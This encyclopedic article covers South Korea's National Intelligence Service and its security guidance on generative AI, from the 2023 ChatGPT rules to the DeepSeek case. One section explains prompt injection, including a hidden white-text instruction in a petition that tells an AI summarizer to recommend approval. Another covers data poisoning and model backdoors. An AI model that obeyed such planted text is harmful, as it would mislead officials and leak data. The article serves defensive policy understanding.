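# South Korea's National Intelligence Service and its security guidance on generative AI

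## Why an intelligence agency sets AI security rules for the South Korean government

The National Intelligence Service (NIS, 국가정보원) is South Korea's main intelligence agency. It reports to the president, gathers intelligence on North Korea and foreign countries, and keeps its budget and staff numbers secret. It also writes the cybersecurity rules for the country's ministries, local governments and public institutions, so it issued the government's security guidelines on ChatGPT in June 2023. It has kept adding to its rules on generative AI (AI that produces content such as text, images or code in response to a request) since then.

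Park Chung Hee's military government founded the agency on 13 June 1961 as the Korean Central Intelligence Agency. Its charter covered domestic and foreign intelligence and criminal investigations. It used those powers against students, dissidents and reporters, and tortured some detainees. The agency became the Agency for National Security Planning in 1981 and took its present name in 1999. Its role shrank under democracy, but it still interfered in politics. Around the 2012 presidential election, NIS officials manipulated online comments to help the conservative candidate, Park Geun-hye. In April 2018 the Supreme Court upheld a four-year prison sentence for Won Sei-hoon, the agency's director during the election.

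In December 2020 the National Assembly voted to move the agency's counterintelligence investigations to the police, who took them over in January 2024. All 187 members present voted for the bill, according to Asia Economy, a Seoul business daily. The bill also removed "domestic security intelligence" from the agency's remit, but it expanded the agency's role in cybersecurity by writing cyber duties into its founding law.

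### The legal basis, and what binds

That law, the NIS Act, lists the agency's duties in Article 4, keeps its organization secret under Article 8 and bans it from politics in Article 11. These article numbers follow KLRI (2021), an English version from the Korea Legislation Research Institute. Beneath the Act is the Cybersecurity Work Regulation (사이버안보 업무규정), a presidential decree dating from 31 December 2020, which the government can change without a vote in parliament. According to the list of articles in KLRI (2024), the decree covers the National Cyber Security Center (Article 4), the public institutions that come under the NIS (Article 7), detailed guidelines (Article 8), preventive measures (Article 9) and the assessment of each body's security (Article 13). Article 9 applies to state agencies, public institutions, schools and government-funded research institutes, according to Chambers'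 *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers.

The NIS does this work through its National Cyber Security Center. The agency describes its role as planning and coordinating cyber policy, establishing guidelines and protecting the nation's major networks, according to NCSI's *Korea (Republic of)*, an entry in an international index of countries' cyber readiness.

Most of the practical detail is in guidelines that the NIS issues itself. In 2023 these were the National Information Security Basic Guidelines. Their successor, the National Cybersecurity Basic Guidelines, came into full force on 1 May 2026, according to *Igloo Corporation Targets Public Security Market* (Kim, 2026). Digital Today, a technology news site, noted that the new guidelines include measures for AI systems and private cloud services and require remote workers and system administrators to use multi-factor authentication.

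How far the guidelines bind a public body depends on the wording of each clause. Until May 2026, they told public bodies to try to keep security staff to at least 10 percent of IT staff and security spending to at least 15 percent of the IT budget. The NIS then rewrote the clause to make both figures mandatory, according to *국정원, 국가·공공기관 사이버보안 평가 강화* (방, 2026). Other parts are still advice. Digital Today reports that public bodies do not have to adopt the National Network Security Framework (N2SF), a newer NIS scheme that sets protection by the importance of data.

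Even the NIS's advice is hard to ignore, because the agency also grades the bodies it advises. In 2026 it rates 153 of them and publishes the grades, 방 reported. The results also count toward the government's management evaluations of state corporations and quasi-governmental institutions, where their weight rose from 0.25 to 0.6 points in 2026. The NIS plans to add education offices and local public corporations in 2027, and the roughly 220 lower-tier local governments in 2028.

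### Who covers what

In the private sector, the Ministry of Science and ICT oversees cybersecurity with the Korea Internet and Security Agency (KISA). According to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026 Comparisons* (2026), the main laws are the Network Act, the Personal Information Protection Act and the Electronic Financial Transactions Act, and several of them often apply to a single incident. Finance has its own regulator, the Financial Services Commission, and its own rule on separating networks. According to the commission's *Temporary Easing of Network Separation Rule Available for More Financial Companies* (2026), it relaxed the rule in September 2026 so that more firms could test frontier AI models for their cyber defenses.

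The Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) is responsible for personal data, regardless of who holds it. It runs a separate rating of public bodies, which can add up to 0.4 points to the same management evaluation. An official who pastes a citizen's file into a chatbot can therefore be in trouble with both the NIS, over the handling of government information, and the PIPC, over the citizen's privacy.

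### Network separation and the security review

Network separation is one of the two NIS controls that matter most for AI. It requires public bodies to keep their internal work networks apart from the internet. The work network handles sensitive data, according to Digital Today's *KISA steps up support for public sector N2SF adoption*. Officials draft documents and open case files there. To look something up online, they have to switch to a second computer or a virtual desktop on the internet side. Files cross between the two sides only through a controlled transfer. A hacker who takes over the internet-side machine therefore has no direct path to the case files, and an official cannot email them out by mistake. The government applied the rule uniformly for 19 years, according to Digital Today reporter Son, whether a document was a secret plan or a public notice.

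Before starting certain kinds of IT project, a public body must pass the security review (보안성 검토). It submits its plan for the project to the NIS, which checks the security of the design.

Suppliers of cloud services, which run on the supplier's computers, also need a security certificate from KISA. According to Chambers, they cannot get one without also passing an NIS assessment. The certificate lasts five years. Formally, public bodies only have to give priority to certified services, but in practice a supplier without a certificate has little chance of selling to them.

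ChatGPT fits badly with this arrangement. The model runs on its owner's servers, so anything an official types or pastes into it travels over the internet to an outside company. Officials cannot reach the service from the work network. They can reach it from the internet side, but to get help with a real work document they must first move the text out of the protected network, which separation is meant to prevent. After that, the public body depends on the company's terms for how long the text is stored and whether it is used to train later models.

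The review has a different gap. It covers projects, so an official who simply opens a free chatbot account in a browser has no plan to submit. If the public body buys the chatbot as a cloud service, the certificate applies, and the rules for foreign suppliers have been strict enough to cause trade friction with the United States. By September 2026 the NIS was consulting on looser rules, partly because AI had increased demand for cloud services, according to 최 (2026), in *[단독]국정원, 클라우드 보안 개정…해외 CSP 공공 진입 문턱 낮춘다*.

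### Spring 2023

Companies were the first to confront the risk of leaking data through ChatGPT. Baek's *Korean companies scramble to issue guidelines for ChatGPT over data leak fears* reports that several of the largest were writing rules for it in April 2023. The chipmaker SK hynix blocked ChatGPT on its internal network and required employees to get security approval to use it. The steelmaker POSCO allowed it only through the company's own communication platform. LG Display relied on training, and Samsung Electronics posted a warning on its staff bulletin board. The concern extended beyond trade secrets to state secrets, which in South Korea include some information about semiconductors.

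On 2 May Samsung went further and banned generative AI services from its internal system. Aju Daily reported that the company had found the chatbot giving answers based on Samsung's own source code. The newspaper did not explain how the chatbot got the code. Employees most likely pasted it into their questions, and a ban addresses that whether or not the chatbot ever repeated the code to anyone outside Samsung.

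The science ministry was less strict. According to unnamed sources in the same article, it sent a notice to its agencies and research institutes that allowed ChatGPT and asked staff to be careful with personal information and confidential work. The sources said the ministry did not want a ban because its job includes promoting the AI industry. The notice went only to organizations under the ministry, and it left each official to judge what being careful meant.

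The NIS could write guidelines for every public body at once. It had started work on its own guidelines with outside experts in April, according to Jung's *Korea's spy agency to release security guidelines on ChatGPT*. One of the experts, Kwon Tae-kyoung of Yonsei University, said security regulations were as important as the technology itself.

### The dispute over a spy agency as security authority

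People were arguing about whether the NIS should have this job long before ChatGPT. Supporters of its role point first to the nature of the attackers. Chae Sung-jun, a professor of military studies at Seokyeong University, made this case in 전자신문's *[ET단상] 국정원법 개정, 사이버안보 역량 복원의 출발점* (2026). Chae wrote that North Korean hackers steal cryptocurrency and weapons technology, and that state-backed groups route their attacks through several countries and hide in ordinary software updates. On this view, waiting for proof of who is responsible wastes the most important hours, and the agency that follows these groups abroad is best placed to recognize them at home.

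Chae used to work at the Institute for National Security Strategy, a think tank tied to the NIS, and was writing about tracing hackers, not about rules for office software. The argument seems to apply to AI guidance that depends on knowing how current attacks work. It gives much weaker support for having an intelligence agency decide whether a clerk may summarize meeting minutes with a chatbot.

Another argument for having a single authority is that every public body follows the same rules, and the same people review projects and grade the results. The government has moved some way in this direction on AI. In March 2025 it made the NIS the lead coordinating agency on AI security, under the National Security Office, according to Sunha Bae and So Jeong Kim in *AI Security Strategy and South Korea’s Challenges*, a commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS. But they also found that the roles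 of the various ministries "remain ambiguous and operate in parallel", and they wanted a separate institution for AI threats to national security. The NIS had already opened its own National AI Security Center in February 2025, according to 방 (2026), *국정원 추진 9대 사이버보안 정책...AI방어팀 세계 첫 구축*.

Civic groups want the agency out of this work. During Moon Jae-in's presidency (2017 to 2022), the NIS Watch Network, a coalition that includes the lawyers' group Minbyun and the campaign group People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, protested outside the National Assembly against two cybersecurity bills. 손 reported for a legal newspaper that the coalition argued a foreign intelligence agency should no more be responsible for preventing cyberattacks than for guarding buildings. The coalition also said that a secretive agency makes a poor partner for companies and that the public cannot properly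 supervise it. It objected most to one bill's plan to link private companies' security monitoring centers to the NIS, which it said would let the agency analyze private traffic. It pointed to a rival bill from the lawmaker Yoon Young-chan, which would have put the president's office in charge and had the science ministry carry out the work.

The NIS rejected the charge of surveillance when it came up again over a 2022 bill. Asia Economy's *NIS Responds to 'Cybersecurity Law Concerns' as "Baseless Claims of Civilian Surveillance"* quotes the agency calling it "completely unfounded legally", since the bill covered only information on attacks by state-backed or international hackers, North Korea, foreigners and people in South Korea connected to them. The bill's wording does limit the agency, but critics doubt that anyone outside the NIS can check that it keeps to that limit, and the events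 of 2012 give some grounds for their concern.

Some of the resistance has come from inside the government. When the NIS proposed wider powers under the Work Regulation in late 2023, officials asked it to make fewer on-site inspections and to give notice before testing their systems for weaknesses. They also worried that offensive measures against hackers abroad could cause diplomatic trouble, according to Daum's *The government concerns about the NIS’s enforcement ordinance to increase cybersecurity*. The NIS answered the privacy criticism by pointing out that the PIPC had agreed to the draft. The lawmaker Yoon Gun-young told the agency to drop the plan, but the government issued a revised decree in March 2024.

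The Asan Institute, a Seoul think tank, supports strong cyber powers for the NIS but objects to basing them on a presidential decree alone. It argues that the constitution allows limits on people's rights only through an act of parliament, so a decree cannot by itself authorize the agency to disable hackers' bases overseas or to pursue South Koreans suspected of working with them. It wants those powers written into the NIS Act, with safeguards like the ones Japan passed in May 2025.

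Parliament amended the Act on 3 September 2026 to let the NIS investigate an attack when it has a well-founded suspicion that an international or state-backed group is behind it. Previously, the NIS could investigate mainly when it had confirmed such a group's involvement. The change also applies to attacks on the private sector. MLex's *South Korean committee approves bill expanding NIS role in suspected cyberattacks* (2026) reported, while the bill was in committee, that it covered suspected hacks of private companies.

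On 25 November the NIS published a matching draft of the Work Regulation. *국정원, 국가배후 해킹조직 정보 수집 확대 추진* (박, 2026) describes some checks the draft would place on the new power. When public bodies hand over data, the agency would be barred from collecting material unrelated to cyber threats. It would also have to show parliament's Intelligence Committee its criteria for suspicion and report to the committee every six months on investigations in the private sector. None of the changes 박 lists would give anyone outside the NIS a say in its guidelines, security reviews or ratings, which it uses to govern AI in public bodies.

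## The 2023 guidelines on ChatGPT and on building secure AI systems

The NIS wrote its June 2023 guidelines (챗GPT 등 생성형 AI 활용 보안 가이드라인) for government departments and agencies. According to Jung, the main worries at the time were leaks of personal or work information and realistic fake news. The agency promised to keep the guidelines up to date. It allowed ChatGPT with conditions, but some governments had been stricter. Russia, China and Cuba had banned ChatGPT, and Italy had banned it in March over privacy, then lifted the ban after its owner, OpenAI, made changes.

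The guidelines list seven threats. A model can give false information in a confident tone. Criminals can use one to write phishing emails or malware. Fraudsters can set up an imitation of ChatGPT and collect whatever people type into it. The real service can also leak data. In March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. The other three threats are flaws in plug-ins (which let the chatbot use other services), browser extensions and APIs (the connections through which other programs send requests to the model). For instance, an extension that can read every page in an official's browser can read the official's webmail.

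For everyday use, the NIS condensed its advice into a card with seven rules:

1. Do not enter sensitive information, such as non-public material or personal data.
2. Check the output for accuracy, ethics and suitability.
3. Do not use the tools for crimes such as hacking or spreading fake news.
4. Make sure that using the output does not infringe copyright or break other laws.
5. Do not deliberately feed a model false information.
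6. Check that plug-ins and extensions are safe before using them.
7. Use strong security settings on the login account.

Most of this is ordinary good conduct. Rule 6 is hard for a clerk to follow, because a clerk has no practical way to inspect the code of a browser extension. Rule 1 affects daily work the most, because it determines which tasks an official can give to a chatbot.

### What officials may use on each network

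Rule 1 applies differently depending on which network the official is using. On the internal work network, officials may use only a dedicated internal service. On the internet-connected network, they may use outside services such as ChatGPT, but may not enter sensitive data into them.

The rule applies even if the company promises to delete the text after 30 days, or the official has switched off the setting that lets the company train on it. This makes the rule easy to state and teach, and a supplier cannot get an exception for sensitive data by offering better terms.

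### Rules for building a system

A public body that wants to use AI on internal documents therefore needs its own system, and the guidelines have separate rules for building one. They distinguish systems for internal use from systems that serve the public. An assistant for staff can run on the work network and use internal files, since the questions and answers don't have to leave that network. A public chatbot has to be reachable from the internet, so anyone can try to extract information it learned in training.

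The guidelines also restrict where data may be sent. They cover cloud use because a system in a supplier's data center sends data out of the building even if only staff can log in. The project also has to pass the NIS security review.

Each stage of a model's life also has technical safeguards, most of them meant to keep the model from revealing its training data. Developers should remove duplicates from the data, because a model is much more likely to memorize a passage it has seen many times. During training they can use differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single record has much influence on the result. In its basic form, adding or removing one person's record may change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε is a number the developer chooses. When ε is 0.1, that is a change of about 10 percent. A smaller ε gives more privacy but usually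 a less accurate model. Once the model is in use, limits on its output can block answers that contain, for example, a resident registration number. If the training data included records that should have been left out, machine unlearning is meant to remove their influence without retraining the whole model.

None of these safeguards is a guarantee. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), an intelligence agency that also handles cybersecurity, gives similar advice in guidance that the NIS later endorsed. It says that anonymization, differential privacy and similar methods can limit the damage when attackers extract training data but do not prevent the extraction. A public body that buys access to a finished model also cannot apply several of the safeguards itself, since only the company that trained the model can clean the training data.

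### An example: summarizing an unpublished report

Suppose a ministry official wants a chatbot to cut a 60-page draft report on bus subsidies, stored on the work network, to one page. If the ministry has a dedicated internal service on that network, the official can use it but should check the summary against the draft. Hardly any ministry had such a service in mid-2023.

Without such a service, the official could move the file to the internet side and paste it into ChatGPT. Rule 1 forbids this because the report is not public. Deleting the names would not make it allowed, since the card bars non-public material as well as personal data.

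The official may still ask ChatGPT how to structure a one-page summary for a minister, or have it summarize last year's report, which the ministry has published. The official may also paste in the new report once it is published. The ministry could build its own summarizing tool, but it would first need a budget, a plan and a security review.

The rule makes good sense for a draft on troop movements but is harder to defend for one on bus subsidies. The 2023 text made no allowance for unpublished material that would do little harm if it leaked. N2SF later introduced grading data by importance. Enforcement was also weak, because network separation makes it awkward to move a whole file but cannot stop an official from retyping two paragraphs on the internet-connected computer.

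### Prompt injection, agents and text detectors

The 2023 text was ahead of its time in describing prompt injection, an attack in which someone writes text that a model will follow as an instruction. The attacker may type it directly into the chatbot, for example to get around its safety rules. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides the instruction in material that the model will read later. For example, a citizen could submit a petition containing a line of white text on a white background, invisible to the official, that tells any AI summarizing the petition to recommend approval. The attack works because a language model receives instructions and other material as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart.

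The guidelines also covered the misuse of "agent" models, which break a goal into steps and carry them out with other software. Prompt injection is much more serious with agents, because a hidden instruction that would make a chatbot give a bad answer might make an agent with access to a mailbox forward its contents to the attacker. In June 2023 agents were mostly experiments by hobbyists. On 30 April 2026, the US National Security Agency, the Australian Signals Directorate and others released a guide to agents, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, as NSA (2026) announced.

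The guidelines relied on AI-text detectors as a defense. These programs estimate from patterns in the wording whether a machine wrote a text, but they often mistake human writing for machine writing and vice versa, and light editing often fools them. OpenAI withdrew its own detector in July 2023, a month after the guidelines came out, because it was not accurate enough. Even a perfect detector would be of limited use against phishing, since a fraudulent email is just as dangerous when a person wrote it.

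### Slow adoption

President Yoon Suk-yeol told officials in January 2023 to look for ways to use ChatGPT at work, after trying it on his New Year's address. In October, Asia Business Daily complained in *Yoon's Directive to Utilize Generative AI in Public Sector* that ministries had done little in response. It found few cases of generative AI in public work apart from ChatGyeongbuk, a policy support service developed by a regional research institute. Most public bodies cited leaks of personal information, inaccurate answers and high costs as reasons for not using it.

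The article does not mention the NIS guidelines, so it does not prove that they slowed anyone down. They do seem to have made the choice harder for ministries, which could not use outside services for internal documents and faced what the newspaper called an "astronomical" cost to build a government model. Japan's government, by contrast, was paying Microsoft about 2.5 billion won a year to use ChatGPT for ministry work, with plans to draft answers to parliament and prepare meeting minutes. Under the NIS rules, a South Korean official could probably not have put most such drafts into an outside service.

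The NIS guidelines are also hard to compare with the many others in circulation. In *A Study on the Improvement of Domestic Policies and Guidelines*, Kim, Seok and colleagues (2023) examined AI policies and guidelines from South Korean regulators, ministries and lawmakers, and scored eight of them on reliability, safety, accuracy, ethics, risk management and transparency. They did not score the NIS guidelines, which they left for future research. Nearly all eight did well on reliability and transparency. Only one, a policy paper from the PIPC, earned full marks on risk management, and the other seven only touched on it. Several left each company to manage risk by its own standards.

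### The November 2023 guidelines for developers

Five months after issuing its own guidelines, the NIS signed the *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published on 27 November 2023. The NCSC led the work with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). According to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (2023), 23 agencies from 18 countries backed the text. NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security* calls the guidelines the first of their kind "to be agreed globally", although China did not sign them. The 16 companies and institutes that contributed included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, but none were South Korean.

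The NIS co-sealed the guidelines, which means it added its name and seal to guidance led by agencies in other countries. This did not oblige it to change its own rules or to check whether anyone in South Korea followed the advice. The signatories agreed to "endorse and co-seal" the text, and CISA (2023) described the contents as "suggestions and mitigations". The document disclaims liability for any losses from its use. According to NCSC's *Introducing guidelines for secure AI system development*, only the two lead agencies promised to review it regularly. Co-sealing did put the NIS on record as agreeing with the advice, which is useful if someone later asks why its own rules differ.

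The Korean edition, NCSC and CISA's *안전한 AI 시스템 개발을 위한 지침*, divides the advice into four stages.

**Secure design.** Developers should work out who might attack the system and what would happen if it failed, and ask whether the task needs AI at all. A simpler model that people can interpret may be safer than a large one. If the AI can trigger actions, such as changing files, developers should restrict those actions. If the system sends data to an outside API, it should control what data leaves, for example by making users log in and confirm before sending potentially sensitive data.

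The secure development stage covers suppliers, record-keeping and protection of the models, data, prompts and logs. An organization should also handle an AI's output according to the sensitivity of the input, so a summary of a secret report needs the same care as the report itself.

To deploy an AI system securely, developers should guard against people who copy the model or reconstruct its training data by asking it many questions. They should release the system only after security tests such as red-teaming, in which testers attack it with the owner's permission. They should also prepare for incidents and tell users where their data goes and whether staff will read it or use it to retrain the model.

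**Secure operation and maintenance.** Operators should watch for sudden or gradual changes in how the system behaves, and log what people enter as far as privacy law allows. They should test a major update as they would a new version, because changes to the data or prompts can affect how the system behaves.

Prompt injection also appears in this document, but the Korean edition translates it as 신속한 주입, roughly "speedy injection", mistaking "prompt" for the adjective meaning "quick". An official who knew the attack from the June guidelines might not have recognized it from that term.

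The main difference from the NIS's June rules, which told officials what not to type, is that the November guidelines make providers of AI components responsible for the security of everyone further down the supply chain. The guidelines reason that users usually lack the "visibility and/or expertise" to judge the risks of the systems they use, according to the English text quoted in *CISA, UK NCSC, and 17 Other Countries Issue Landmark Joint Guidelines* (2023), by the US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Providers should make the safest setting the default, and where they cannot remove a risk, they should explain it and advise people on how to use the product safely. Davis Wright Tremaine connects this approach to American cybersecurity strategy, which aims to move responsibility for software security from users to producers.

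The two approaches are compatible, and officials need the June rules as long as providers fall short of the November ones. The November text's definition of a provider includes any public authority or other body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name. A ministry that builds an internal chatbot under the June guidelines is therefore also a provider, and all four stages of the November advice apply to it.

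### The March 2026 statement on AI supply chains

A ministry in that position rarely builds an AI system from scratch. It may download an open model, buy data, install free software libraries and hire a contractor to put them together. These sources make up its AI supply chain, the subject of a joint statement that the NIS announced on 5 March 2026. According to Asia Business Daily's *NIS and Overseas Cybersecurity Agencies Announce AI Supply Chain Risks*, the NIS said that the Australian Signals Directorate prepared the recommendations and asked it to take part.

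Australia had first published the text on 16 October 2025, about five months before the March version. The March version added co-sealing agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on supply chain risks and mitigations for artificial intelligence* gives the same list. Including Australia, that makes eight countries, ten fewer than in 2023. The NIS's figure of seven is correct if it leaves out South Korea.

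The co-sealing agencies also helped revise the text. The Australian Signals Directorate's list of changes, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), shows that the structure stayed largely the same. The new parts cover assessing the supply chain, revising risk management, quarantining external data and testing whether a model performs as expected. The list does not link any change to a particular agency, so the NIS's contribution is unclear.

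The guidance covers data, models, software, hardware and outside services in turn. The main danger with data is poisoning, where an attacker alters the training material so that the model performs worse or reacts to a certain input in a way the attacker planned. Poisoned data can also carry an indirect prompt injection. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends keeping outside data on an isolated system and moving it inside only after it passes a scan there.

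Some file formats for downloaded models can contain code that runs as soon as someone loads the model, so the guidance recommends formats that hold only the model's numbers. An attacker can also hide malware among those numbers, where antivirus software may not scan, or plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when its input contains a secret trigger. Checksums and digital signatures show whether a file has changed since its publisher released it, but they don't help if the publisher's copy was already harmful. Performance tests can catch some of the problems that these checks miss, although a backdoor is designed to pass them.

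The guidance addresses outside services through contracts, in which customers can forbid a supplier to train on their data, specify where the supplier may store it and reserve the right to audit. The June 2023 rules did not allow for this kind of negotiation with sensitive data. The guidance lets each organization decide which measures to put first, based on its own assessment of the risks.

The NIS's summary of the statement is mostly faithful, but its recommendation of "network separation or independent authentication" for AI infrastructure reflects Korean practice more than the original text. The original recommends that organizations segment their hardware appropriately within the network and run separate management networks, which administrators use to control the machines. This is much narrower than the Korean practice of keeping a whole work network off the internet. That practice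 is good at keeping a ministry's documents from leaking, but it does little about a backdoor in a model that the ministry's own staff have downloaded, approved and moved to the work network.

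## Warnings about North Korean hackers and DeepSeek, 2024 to 2026

In January 2024, a senior NIS official, speaking anonymously, told reporters that North Korean hackers were using generative AI to search for targets and look up the techniques they needed, according to Yonhap's *N. Korea attempts to use generative AI for hacking attacks*. The official said that North Korea had not yet used it in an attack.

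The NIS does not seem to have offered any evidence for this that outsiders could check. Yonhap's report of the briefing names no AI service, hacking group or victim. The agency gave more detail about hacking in general, reporting an average of 1.62 million attempts a day against the public sector in 2023, 36 percent more than the year before. It attributed 80 percent of these attempts to North Korea and 5 percent to China.

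Most of those attempts were probably automated scans that failed. The security firm S2W counts incidents instead, and its numbers are far smaller. It found 147 attacks worldwide by state-backed groups from North Korea, China and Russia in the second half of 2025, and 7.5 percent more (about 158) in the first half of 2026 (Park, 2026, *State-sponsored cyberattacks from N. Korea, China, Russia rise 7.5%*). Neither total shows how many of the attacks involved AI.

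The NIS also said the targets followed the priorities of North Korea's leader, Kim Jong-un. Hackers went after farming and fisheries institutions in early 2023, after Kim called for plans to end food shortages. In August and September, when Kim wanted a stronger navy, they concentrated on shipbuilders. If hackers have to learn about a new industry whenever Kim's priorities change, a chatbot that speeds up the research is useful to them even if it doesn't write malware.

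### What AI companies and security firms found

AI companies are well placed to check such claims because they can see what their customers type. In February 2024, a few weeks after the briefing, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had closed accounts linked to five state-backed hacking groups. One was a North Korean group that security researchers usually call Kimsuky. It had asked OpenAI's models about defense experts and organizations in the Asia-Pacific region and about publicly known software flaws, which closely matches the NIS account. It had also asked for help with simple scripts and text for phishing emails, which is a little closer to an attack. OpenAI judged that its models added little to what the hackers could already do with ordinary tools.

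Later company reports describe more serious uses. Google reported in January 2025 that North Koreans were using its Gemini chatbot to research jobs and draft cover letters, probably as part of the scheme to get North Korean IT workers hired abroad under false names. The NIS had warned about these workers at its 2024 briefing, but Yonhap did not mention them using AI. In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that such workers were relying on its Claude models to get jobs and do the work. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude to carry out most of a spying campaign against about 30 organizations. By then the NIS's distinction between using AI to look things up and using it to attack no longer held, at least for China.

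In August 2026 the South Korean security firm Genians said it had found evidence that Kimsuky had set up software for running AI models on its own computers, along with a system that lets a model search a collection of documents, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korean Hacking Group Builds AI Tools for Cyberattacks, Report Says* (2026). With this setup the group could analyze stolen files without sending them to an outside service, and AI companies could not see what it was doing with the models. Genians also found coding assistants and AI-written documents that imitated investment reports. It concluded that Kimsuky was moving beyond using AI to write bait and toward combining it with malware development. The Polish newspaper Nasz Dziennik noted in *Korea Płd./ Raport* (2026) that nobody had independently verified the findings.

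An intelligence agency could help fill this gap, but the NIS has said little in public. On 29 October 2026 it told lawmakers that North Korea had created an organization to lead the development of AI for defense. Yoo Young-ha, the senior member of the conservative People Power Party on parliament's Intelligence Committee, passed this on to reporters, according to *국정원 "北, 국방 AI 기술 육성 총괄조직 신설"* (송, 2026). The article gives no name, date or source for the organization. The claim concerns military technology in general and does not show any change in how North Korea hacks.

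Earlier that month, hackers using AI were reported to have broken into the networks of South Korean financial companies and the state power company, KEPCO. Park Ji-won, a lawmaker and former NIS head, wrote on Facebook that the agency had detected the KEPCO hack and notified the company, according to 배 (2026), in *박지원 “국정원에 AI해킹 대비 ‘○○○ 프로젝트’, 적극 활용해야”*. He also mentioned an NIS project against AI hacking, whose name the newspaper printed only as "○○○". Park was arguing for a bigger NIS role and did not say who was behind the attacks. The September 2026 amendment that lets the NIS act on suspicion was about three months from taking effect.

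### The joint response team

On 13 May 2026 the National Security Office, part of the president's office, called a meeting about the threat from AI models that are good at finding security flaws. It cited recent models with hacking and security abilities, such as Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Asia Business Daily's *National Security Office Holds Meeting to Review AI Hacking Threats*. Officials expected such models to sharply increase the number of known flaws, and discussed how companies and public bodies could fix them quickly enough.

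The meeting kept the existing division of labor between the science ministry and the NIS, with the defense ministry covering the military. It added a joint response team of technical experts from these and other ministries, who would share information about flaws and act on it at once. Sharing makes sense because a bank, a ministry and an army base may all run the same software. Without a shared channel, the NIS could warn the ministry about a flaw while the bank heard nothing. The plan as reported does not specify the team's head, size or budget.

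The science ministry and KISA, the internet security agency, were using AI to look for flaws in critical infrastructure and widely used software. But by October the government had left operating funds for KISA's new vulnerability management center out of its 2027 budget proposal, according to 안 and 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] "AI 해킹 관련 센터 운영 예산 반영 안돼*. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, promised to seek the money with parliament's help. He also wanted to bring forward an AI model specialized in security, originally due in July 2027. On 23 October he said South Korea might need to develop its own frontier model to counter AI hacking, according to 이 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프런티어 모델 개발 필요성도 있다"…AI 해킹 대응·부처 협력 강화*.

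### DeepSeek arrives, January and February 2025

The NIS was worried about DeepSeek as the supplier of a chatbot that officials might use. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company based in Hangzhou, put its app on the South Korean market on 15 January 2025. About 1.2 million people in the country used the app on their phones in the fourth week of January, making it second only to ChatGPT, according to an analysis by the research firm Wiseapp Retail reported in Associated Press' *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025).

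On 3 February the NIS sent ministries a letter stressing security precautions for using generative AI such as DeepSeek in official work. The next day the interior ministry sent its own letter to central government agencies and the 17 provincial and metropolitan governments. It asked officials to keep personal information out of generative AI and not to trust the output blindly. A ministry official said the letter also covered ChatGPT and "does not prohibit the use of generative AI", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government Issues Official Notice Advising Caution in Using DeepSeek*. Officials had been under a stricter rule since June 2023, when the NIS told them not to enter any sensitive data.

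Each public body therefore decided for itself whether to block DeepSeek. The foreign and defense ministries were among the first, and other ministries and the police followed, according to The Korea Times' *Korean DeepSeek users' data sent to ByteDance* (2025). Hyundai, Samsung Electronics, LG Electronics, SK hynix and the four largest banking groups also kept it off their employees' computers. Most of this happened before the NIS published any findings.

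The NIS released its findings on 9 February. The Asia Business Daily's *NIS: "DeepSeek, Excessive Personal Data Collection"* reported that the agency had carried out a "technical verification" and promised a thorough inspection with other agencies. DeepSeek did not immediately answer a request for comment, according to Reuters in The Edge Malaysia's *South Korean spy agency says DeepSeek 'excessively' collects personal data* (2025).

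### The PIPC's case

The PIPC, the data protection authority, had begun its own inquiry on 31 January by writing to DeepSeek's headquarters. It soon found that the app was sending user data to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. DeepSeek admitted that it had not fully considered South Korean privacy law, and on the PIPC's recommendation it suspended new downloads at 6 p.m. on 15 February. People who already had the app could keep using it, and DeepSeek remained available through web browsers.

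On 24 April the PIPC became the first authority worldwide to publish the results of an investigation into DeepSeek, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). The PIPC found that DeepSeek had sent data to three companies in China and one in the United States without getting users' consent or disclosing the transfers in its privacy policy, which was available only in Chinese and English. The app also had no way to check whether a user was under 14.

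The PIPC estimated that this affected about 1.5 million users, based on about 50,000 users a day over one month, according to RFA's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). It seems to have multiplied the daily users by the number of days, which would count someone who opened the app on ten days as ten people, so the real number could be much lower. However, Wiseapp's figure of 1.2 million users in a single week suggests that it was not.

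For clear violations, the PIPC recommended that DeepSeek establish a legal basis for sending data abroad, destroy the user prompts it had already transferred and publish its privacy policy in Korean. If DeepSeek accepted these recommendations within ten days, they would have the force of a corrective order, and it would have to report on its progress within 60 days. Where the law was less clear, the PIPC recommended improvements such as better security and a representative in South Korea.

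The app returned to the stores on 28 April with a Korean privacy policy that named the four foreign recipients and let users refuse the transfers. An official told The Asia Business Daily that the PIPC had not yet verified that DeepSeek had destroyed the old prompts (*DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*). Digital Policy Alert's database entry *Republic of Korea* lists the case as concluded on 27 November 2025. But the event on that date was a competition for good administrative practice, so the listing is weak evidence that DeepSeek had done everything the PIPC asked.

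DeepSeek was much less cooperative in Italy than in South Korea, and argued that EU law did not apply to it. Christakis and Raj (2026) report in *DeepSeek One Year Later* that the Italian ban was still in force a year later. They attribute the difference in cooperation partly to the PIPC's record of tough enforcement. The PIPC's decision did not require any ministry to lift its block, since an app can comply with privacy law and still be unsuitable for government documents.

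### Checking the NIS's claims

MLex's *Problems with DeepSeek privacy practices confirmed, South Korea spy agency says* (2025) called the NIS statement a rare list of "specific and confirmed problems". That description is fair for some of the statement's six main claims but too generous for others. The NIS could test the app from outside and read its terms, while the PIPC could also get documents from the company, so the PIPC's findings are a useful check on the NIS's claims.

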